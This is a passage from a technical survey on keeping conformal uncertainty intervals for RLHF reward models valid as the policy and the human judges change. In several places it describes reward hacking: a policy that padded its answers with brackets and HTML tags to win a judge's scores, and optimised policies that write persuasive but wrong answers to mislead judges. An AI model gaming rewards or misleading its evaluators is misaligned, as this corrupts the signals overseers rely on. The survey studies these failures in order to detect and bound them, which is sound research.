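| KL divergence from the calibration policy | Coverage of S ± 1.645 in the example | Lowest coverage the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 88% | 74% |
| 1 nat | 74% | 31% |
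| 2.3 nats | 55% | 0% |
| 10 nats | 6% | 0% |

A policy reaches the worst case only if it raises the probability of every missed response by the same factor and lowers the probability of all the others. Training on scores does this only to the extent that the missed responses are also the ones with high scores. This overlap is partial in the example and almost complete with the magic phrase.

A bound based on total variation distance, like the one *C-GRPO* (2026) gives for covariate shift, is looser. This distance is at most √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality, so adding it to α gives a miscoverage bound of 32% when D is 0.1 nats and 81% when D is 1 nat.

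### How far training moves a policy

Whether these bounds are useful depends on how much divergence real training produces. The bounds apply to the divergence for whole responses, but researchers often report an average per token, as *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) does. The total for a response is the sum over its tokens.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports the KL divergence from the reference policy for two runs that trained a language model on mathematics problems. The divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in the successful run but reached only 0.003 in the other, where the policy barely moved. If these numbers are totals for a response, the bound allows 24% miscoverage after the successful run and 12% after the other. If they are averages per token and a response has 200 tokens, the totals are about 17 and 0.6 nats. The bound then gives no guarantee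 for the successful run and allows 54% miscoverage for the other.

The divergence can also be estimated from the penalty strength, β. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that the optimal policy's penalised reward can't be lower than the reference policy's, so its divergence from the reference policy is at most the gain in reward divided by β. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a default β of 0.05 in its experiments on summaries and dialogue. At that setting, a gain of one point on the reward model's scale permits up to 20 nats of divergence. To be sure of staying below 2.3 nats, the developer would have to limit the gain to about 0.12 points. A policy trained for too long can also exceed the limit, as *Style-Debiased DPO* notes for preference training.

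According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recent work on tasks with rule-based rewards has generally removed the penalty to let the policy move further from its starting point. They warn that removing it when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge risks reward hacking.

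The KL divergence also predicts overoptimisation poorly. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference policy without an immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar divergences. A KL budget that preserved coverage for one model might therefore not preserve it for another.

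### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the coverage of conformal intervals for human ratings changes as a policy optimises against the reward model. In the closest experiment, Lee and colleagues found that coverage stayed above its target during training, but their policy only picked among candidates it was given, so it could not discover new ways of earning a high score.

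Outside reward modelling, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) measured the coverage of standard conformal intervals as the new policy moved away from the one that produced the calibration data. In one experiment, coverage fell steadily below the 90% target. In another, it rose from 91% to 96%, so the intervals became wider than necessary. A change of policy can therefore raise or lower coverage. The reason to expect a fall in reward learning is that optimisation selects for high scores.

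Ackermann and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy, which is related to coverage but different from it, while training a 1-billion-parameter summariser to optimise that model's reward. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. At intervals they sampled summaries from the current policy, had the larger model label them, and computed the smaller model's Bradley–Terry loss on those labels. They also periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the policy's gradient grew large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the smaller model's loss fell with it.

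So the reward model's accuracy did not simply decay with distance from the starting point. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. A sharp peak, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, is more likely to be an error than a broad plateau. Penalising large gradients steers the policy away from these peaks. They concede that the method could also lead a policy to a plateau where the reward is wrong.

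In their experiments with a language model as judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly before training. A judge of the same size, which could see the right answer, scored its solutions from 1 to 5. Training the model to maximise that score without a penalty reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty to 67.8%. In a run with a smaller policy, the judge's scores climbed sharply while accuracy peaked early and fell, and the model began to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Intervals calibrated on the original model's answers would probably have been useless by then, but the experiment did not include any.

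### Conformal methods that allow for selection

Jin and Ren aim directly at coverage for the cases that somebody selects. Their method, called JOMI, has three steps.

1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases.
2. For each calibration case, swap it with the selected case and apply the rule again. Keep the calibration case if the rule would have selected it too.
3. Set the threshold from the errors of the calibration cases that remain, using the usual rank rule.

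The remaining cases have passed the same test as the selected one, so they are exchangeable with it even after selection. For best-of-N, a calibration response passes if it scores higher than the runner-up. The selection rule can be more complicated, and may even depend on the prediction sets themselves. For example, a developer could get valid intervals for all responses whose original lower bound was above 5.

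Jin and Ren's method doesn't require a model of the errors, but the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable before selection, and the selection rule must ignore the order of the calibration cases. Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in best-of-N because all the candidates answer one prompt, while the calibration responses answer many. On an easy prompt, for example, even the runner-up may score higher than most calibration responses.

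The developer can avoid this problem by calibrating only on the winning response to each prompt. In the normal example with N = 100, this gives intervals of S ± 2.76, which cover 90% of winners. They are more than twice as wide as S/2 ± 1.16, because they are still centred on a score that is too high.

Severe selection also leaves few usable calibration responses. On average, a fraction 2/(N + 1) of them score higher than the runner-up among N candidates. With 1,000 calibration responses, that leaves about 20 for N = 100 but only about two for N = 1,000. A 90% interval needs at least nine, so for N = 1,000 JOMI would usually have to return the whole scale.

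Reinforcement learning does not fit this framework. JOMI handles selection among candidates from the calibration policy, but a trained policy writes responses that the calibration policy might not produce in a million attempts. No selection rule could have picked these responses from the old ones, so the calibration set has no comparable cases to keep. The developer has to collect new labels or know how much more likely each response has become under the new policy.

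## Restoring coverage after the policy or the judges change

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so a developer can calculate how much more likely a response has become under a new policy. If the judges would still rate any given response as they did before, that calculation is enough to restore coverage without new labels. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. A change in the judges is harder to correct for, because the policy's probabilities don't show how the judges' ratings have changed.

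### Weighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a known change in the inputs by weighting the calibration errors. Let π₀ be the policy that wrote the calibration responses and π the new policy. The weight of a prompt and response x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt).

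For a new case x, calibration error i gets the share w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)). The new case gets the remaining share, and the method treats its error as infinite. The threshold is the smallest value q̂ for which the errors up to q̂ have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the usual rank rule.

Suppose 80% of the old policy's answers were plain and 20% sounded very confident. Under the new policy, 60% are confident, but the distribution of answers within each kind is unchanged. Plain answers then have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and confident ones a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the calibration set has 80 plain and 19 confident answers and the new answer is confident, the weights add up to 40 + 57 + 3 = 100. For 90% coverage, the calibration errors above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 7, because the new answer's weight of 3 counts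 toward the 10 allowed. At most two confident answers can then have errors above the threshold, whereas the unweighted rule would allow nine.

In the proof for exchangeable data, each of the n + 1 examples was equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to w(x), because the new example is more likely to be a response that the new policy favours. The shares equal these probabilities, so coverage is again at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires that the ratio w(x) is correct and that the new policy produces no responses that were impossible under the old one. The same weights could be applied to UARM, since Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem for it assumes that the policy's responses are exchangeable with the calibration data.

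Tibshirani's team tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They repeatedly drew test sets that over-represented some wing shapes and conditions. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of these cases and weighted intervals covered 90.8%.

The likelihood ratio is usually unknown. The developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its odds as weights. This gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, but those inputs had only five dimensions. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, describes this estimate as ill-posed for high-dimensional inputs such as long sequences. If the estimate is wrong, the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

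With a language model, the developer can multiply the ratios of the token probabilities instead. These must be the probabilities the system samples from, including the effects of its temperature and any rule that discards unlikely tokens. If the old policy discarded a token that the new one uses, the ratio is infinite and the old labels can't help. The calculation also assumes that the prompts haven't changed. If users start asking about different things, the developer needs a separate ratio for that shift, which the language model doesn't supply.

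### How many labels the weights use up

Weighting makes a few calibration cases count for a lot and the rest for little, which leaves less information to set the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with a standard formula for the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

The formula for n_eff is a rule of thumb, but it worked well on the wing data. Weighted conformal prediction's coverage varied between calibration sets about as much as it did for the unweighted method with n_eff cases. In the example with plain and confident answers, n_eff is about half the size of the calibration set.

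For best-of-N, the weight of a response is N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of the base policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. The developer can estimate F without human labels by sampling more responses and scoring them with the reward model. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so the effective sample size of n calibration cases is about n(2N − 1)/N², or about 2% of n when N = 100.

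Training with a KL penalty can leave even less of the calibration set usable. For a policy at a KL divergence of D, the usable fraction is at most e^(−D), on average over large samples. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and errors, it is e^(−2D).

| New policy | KL divergence (nats) | What 1,000 labels are worth | Labels needed to be worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.4 | 190 | 5,300 |
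| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 2 | 500,000 |
| KL penalty, normal example | 1 | 135 | 7,400 |
| KL penalty, normal example | 2.3 | 10 | 100,000 |
| KL penalty, normal example | 10 | Almost nothing | 485 billion |

Best-of-N is cheaper at a given divergence because its weights never exceed N, while a KL penalty sets no such limit.

The interval also becomes infinite when the new case's own share of the total weight exceeds α. A response with the highest possible score has a weight of N, so at α = 0.1 its interval is infinite unless there are at least about 9N calibration cases. With 500 calibration cases and N = 100, about 44% of the winning responses would get an infinite interval. For a KL-penalised policy at 10 nats in the normal example, a typical response would need at least 200,000 calibration cases to get a finite interval. The coverage guarantee still holds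 in all these cases, but only because an infinite interval always contains the true value.

If the judges are still available, it is usually better to have them rate responses from the new policy. Ratings of 1,000 best-of-100 winners are as useful as 50,000 weighted labels on the old policy's responses. Weighting the old labels makes more sense when new ones are slow to arrive, or when the policy changes so often that new labels would soon be out of date.

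The downside is also smaller if a few features explain the whole change. Tibshirani and colleagues give an example in which ancestry affects people's genes and genes affect their life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the weights can depend on ancestry alone. Similarly, the weights of 0.5 and 3 above depend only on whether an answer sounds confident. But this works only if the new policy writes the same confident answers as the old one, just more often. A policy that has found a new way to earn a high score doesn't meet this condition.

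### When the labels shape the policy

The weighted method assumes that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration labels, but in reward learning the labels shape the policy through the reward model. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its application is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes new ones that it predicts will be better.

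If the developer has kept a separate calibration set and used it only for calibration, feedback causes no extra difficulty. Given the training labels, the policy is fixed and the calibration labels are independent of it, so ordinary weights work.

When labels are too scarce to split, Fannjiang's team use every label for both training and calibration. They weight each example i by its likelihood ratio under the policy that would have resulted if the new case had replaced example i in the training data. Because the new case's label is unknown, this must be repeated for every candidate label, which in general means retraining the model (n + 1) times per candidate. For linear models, algebra reduces this to n + 1 fits, but for a language model even one extra round of training takes a lot of compute. Ordinary weights are a reasonable substitute if changing a single label hardly affects the policy,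 which is plausible for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

In their experiments, the design policy chose proteins with probability proportional to e^(λ·prediction). This is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reference policy is uniform and λ = 1/β. On fluorescent proteins, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But with 96 or 192 training proteins and λ = 6, many intervals contained every brightness in the dataset. In a second experiment, they set aside 10,000 of more than 8 million labelled virus proteins for calibration. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

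*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to many rounds, in which each new label can influence the next choice. It weights each example i by the probability that i is the newest one, which is the total likelihood of all orderings that put i last, divided by the total likelihood of all orderings. With these weights, coverage holds for any joint distribution that has a density, even if the data are not exchangeable.

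The exact weights are hard to compute because there are so many orderings. If a developer starts with 1,000 labels and adds five, one at a time, the weights require about 10¹⁵ terms even after simplification. Prinster and Stanton's team therefore track only the last few rounds. Tracking the last two of the five rounds reduces the work to about a million terms. In ten rounds of protein design, ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method fell below the target coverage. Tracking three or four rounds kept coverage at the target, although some intervals were still infinite.

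### Capping the policy instead of widening the interval

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose λ, for example by stopping before too many become infinite. But using the intervals to pick a policy voids their guarantee, because a developer who keeps the most ambitious policy that still looks safe will tend to pick one that, by chance, looks safer on the calibration data than it is. *Conformal Policy Control*, which Fannjiang co-wrote, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration.

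The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π that may not be safe. The loss is something the developer can observe, such as whether an answer contains a false claim. For a cap c, the method defines a compromise between the two policies:

π_c(response | prompt) ∝ min(π(response | prompt), c · π₀(response | prompt)).

A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy. The procedure has four steps.

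1. Collect responses from the safe policy, record their losses, and keep some of them for calibration.
2. Starting from the smallest cap, weight each calibration loss by how much more likely π_c makes that response. Add the largest possible loss, B, with the largest weight that a new response could have.
3. Raise the cap until the weighted average loss exceeds α, and use the last cap before that.
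4. To answer a prompt, draw a response from π and accept it with probability min(1, c·π₀/π). If it is rejected, draw again.

In the earlier example, if 2% of plain answers and 10% of confident ones contain a false claim, the safe policy has an error rate of 3.6% and the optimised policy 6.8%. If the developer tolerates a 5% error rate, unlimited calibration data would give a cap of 1.2. The system would then accept every plain answer it draws and 40% of the confident ones, so 37.5% of its final answers would be confident. With 1,000 calibration cases that match these rates, the extra B lowers this share to about 35%, and with 100 cases to about 24%. Having less calibration data therefore makes the policy more cautious, whereas with ordinary weighting it would widen the intervals.

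Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures stability as the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If a swap changes the cap by 2% on average, a 5% limit on false answers becomes 6.9%. The extra term is needed because lowering the cap doesn't always lower the loss, so the standard proof for conformal risk control doesn't apply. The method relies instead on the policy changing smoothly with the cap. Raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%, whatever the losses are, so the developer needs no assumptions about how the world reacts.

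The theorem requires exact weights, but after several rounds these again involve every ordering of the past data. In practice, Prinster's team therefore treat all past responses as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. The guarantee doesn't cover these approximations, so the experiments matter more.

The first experiment tested only the new form of risk control, without changing the policy. The method filtered claims out of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. It met its targets, which ranged from 0.5% to 10%, and kept at least as many true claims as two competing methods, often many more. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the error rates are measured against that model's judgments.

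In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to have labelled in three datasets, where some records violated an artificial constraint. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the learner's predictions improved. On some datasets, predictions improved more than they did without the cap on violations, perhaps because the learner wasted fewer choices.

The third experiment is closest to RLHF. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, and DPO trained it over 20 rounds to score higher on a test function that imitates protein design. Some sequences are infeasible, like proteins that a cell can't produce. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without the cap. With the cap, it stayed near the chosen limit while the scores still improved. However, the best results came from limits above 60%. Such limits are sensible for a search,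 where infeasible sequences can be discarded, but far too loose for a system that talks to people.

None of these experiments limits the error of a reward model. A developer could do that by defining the loss as 1 when a judge's rating falls outside the reward model's interval. The cap would then keep the policy among responses for which the interval is still reliable. In the normal example, the interval S ± 1.645 misses 10% of the reference policy's responses. If the developer tolerated 15%, a policy trained with a KL penalty could move only about 0.3 nats from the reference policy, gaining 0.55 in true reward. A better reward model would let the policy move further. The shrunken interval S/2 ± 1.16, for example, misses 10% at every divergence, so the misses alone would never stop the policy.

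The guarantee holds on average over prompts, assuming the mix of prompts stays the same. It also applies to the observed loss, so if the loss is a judge's verdict that an answer is harmful, the guarantee limits how often judges reach that verdict.

### When the judges change

All the methods so far assume that a given response would get the same distribution of ratings as before. This can fail if a company hires new raters, or if the existing ones become stricter as they see better answers. Raters who once believed invented citations may also learn to check them.

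If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the judges become one point harsher, the coverage of a 90% interval falls to 74%. If the policy hasn't changed, every likelihood ratio is still 1, so the weighted method gives the same intervals as before. No weighting of the responses can correct for this, because the change is in how the judges score them.

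Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with a weighted method for label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs with each label stays the same. Harsher judges don't fit that pattern either, because a response that now gets a 4 would have got a 5 before, so the responses rated 4 are better than they used to be.

Without assumptions about the type of change, the developer can still limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, usually a higher one for recent cases. They prove that

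coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after swapping example i with the new case. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new case.

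Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings spread evenly over the past ten months, and each month of age adds one percentage point to the distance from today's ratings. With equal weights, the average distance is 5.5 points, so coverage could fall by up to 11 points, from 90% to 79%. If the weights halve with each month of age, the average distance is 2 points and coverage is at least 86%. However, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 300 ratings.

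The bound holds for any kind of change, including a new policy and new judges at once, but it is often loose. If judges suddenly become one point harsher, it guarantees only about 38% coverage, while the actual coverage is 74%. The developer also doesn't know the distances and would need ratings from the current judges to estimate them. The developer could use those same ratings to recalibrate directly.

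### Adjusting as ratings arrive

If new ratings keep arriving, the developer can correct the intervals without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès proposed the best-known method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a level αₜ that changes after every label:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. The level stays the same on average only if one interval in ten misses.

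After T labels, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof needs no probability theory. Adding up the updates shows that the total excess of misses, times γ, equals the distance the level has moved. That distance is limited. When the level falls below 0, the interval contains every possible rating and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. When the level rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the next update lowers it. The bound therefore holds for any sequence of responses and ratings, even one chosen by an adversary.

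With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound guarantees an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 labels. With γ = 0.05, about 1,900 labels are enough, but three misses in a row would then widen the interval from its usual size to the whole scale.

The guarantee also concerns only the average over time. A method that repeatedly returned the whole scale nine times and then an empty set would satisfy it, whatever the responses were. When the judges become one point harsher, coverage takes roughly 180 labels to recover from 74% to 88% with a step size of 0.005, and the intervals produced in the meantime are less reliable than stated. During fast policy training, the policy could learn to exploit an error in that time. In active-learning experiments that Prinster and colleagues ran in 2024, adaptive conformal inference lost coverage during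 the run, while their weighted method kept it for 70 steps. Their method had exact information about how the inputs were changing, and it wouldn't have the equivalent information about changing judges.

A developer who trains a policy on thousands of responses an hour can't have people rate them all. If judges rate a random sample, the miss rate in that sample estimates the rate among all the responses, and the level adapts to that estimate. The level then adapts only as fast as the judges supply ratings, even if the policy changes faster.

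### Detecting a change

A developer may prefer to keep the old intervals until there is evidence against them, and can look for that evidence by testing whether the examples are still exchangeable. When a new rating arrives, the developer ranks its error among all the errors so far, breaking ties at random. If the examples are exchangeable, these ranks are independent and every rank is equally likely, so a run of unusually large errors is evidence of a change.

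The developer can add up this evidence by betting imaginary money against exchangeability. The developer starts with $1 and multiplies it by 2.5 whenever the new error is among the largest tenth, and by 5/6 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1. The chance that the money ever reaches $100 is then at most 1%, no matter how long the developer watches. After the judges become one point harsher, about 26% of the errors are in the top tenth, and the money typically reaches $100 after about 43 ratings. Statisticians call this running total a conformal martingale, and Prinster and colleagues recommend such monitors for detecting a shift in prompts.

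An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since either a new policy or new judges can produce larger errors. The developer can distinguish the two by asking the current judges to rate some of the old responses again. Those responses haven't changed, so a systematic difference from the earlier ratings must come from the judges. If only the policy is changing, weighted ranks can account for the expected shift and keep the test sensitive to other changes.

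### Judges who were fooled all along

More capable policies may write answers that mislead their judges. The effect on coverage depends on whether the same answers would have misled the judges at calibration. If so, the distribution of ratings for a given answer hasn't changed. The problem is then ordinary covariate shift, and weighting restores coverage for the ratings, but not for the value they were meant to measure.

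Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are persuasive but wrong. Judges give them a 6, and an expert who checked the facts would give them a 2. The reward model predicts a 6, and its intervals for these answers exclude 2. Judges and experts agree on all other answers. A 90% interval covers the expert's rating for about 89% of the reference policy's answers. If optimisation raises the share of persuasive wrong answers to 60%, the interval still covers 90% of the judges' ratings, but only 36% of the experts'.

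None of the methods in this section would reveal the difference. Weighted conformal prediction would keep its guarantee, adaptive conformal inference would have the expected number of misses, and the bet would stay fair because the errors in predicting the judges' ratings haven't grown. Experts would have to check some answers, and those answers should come from the optimised policy. Five random answers from that policy have a 99% chance of including at least one persuasive wrong answer, compared with 63% for a hundred from the reference policy.
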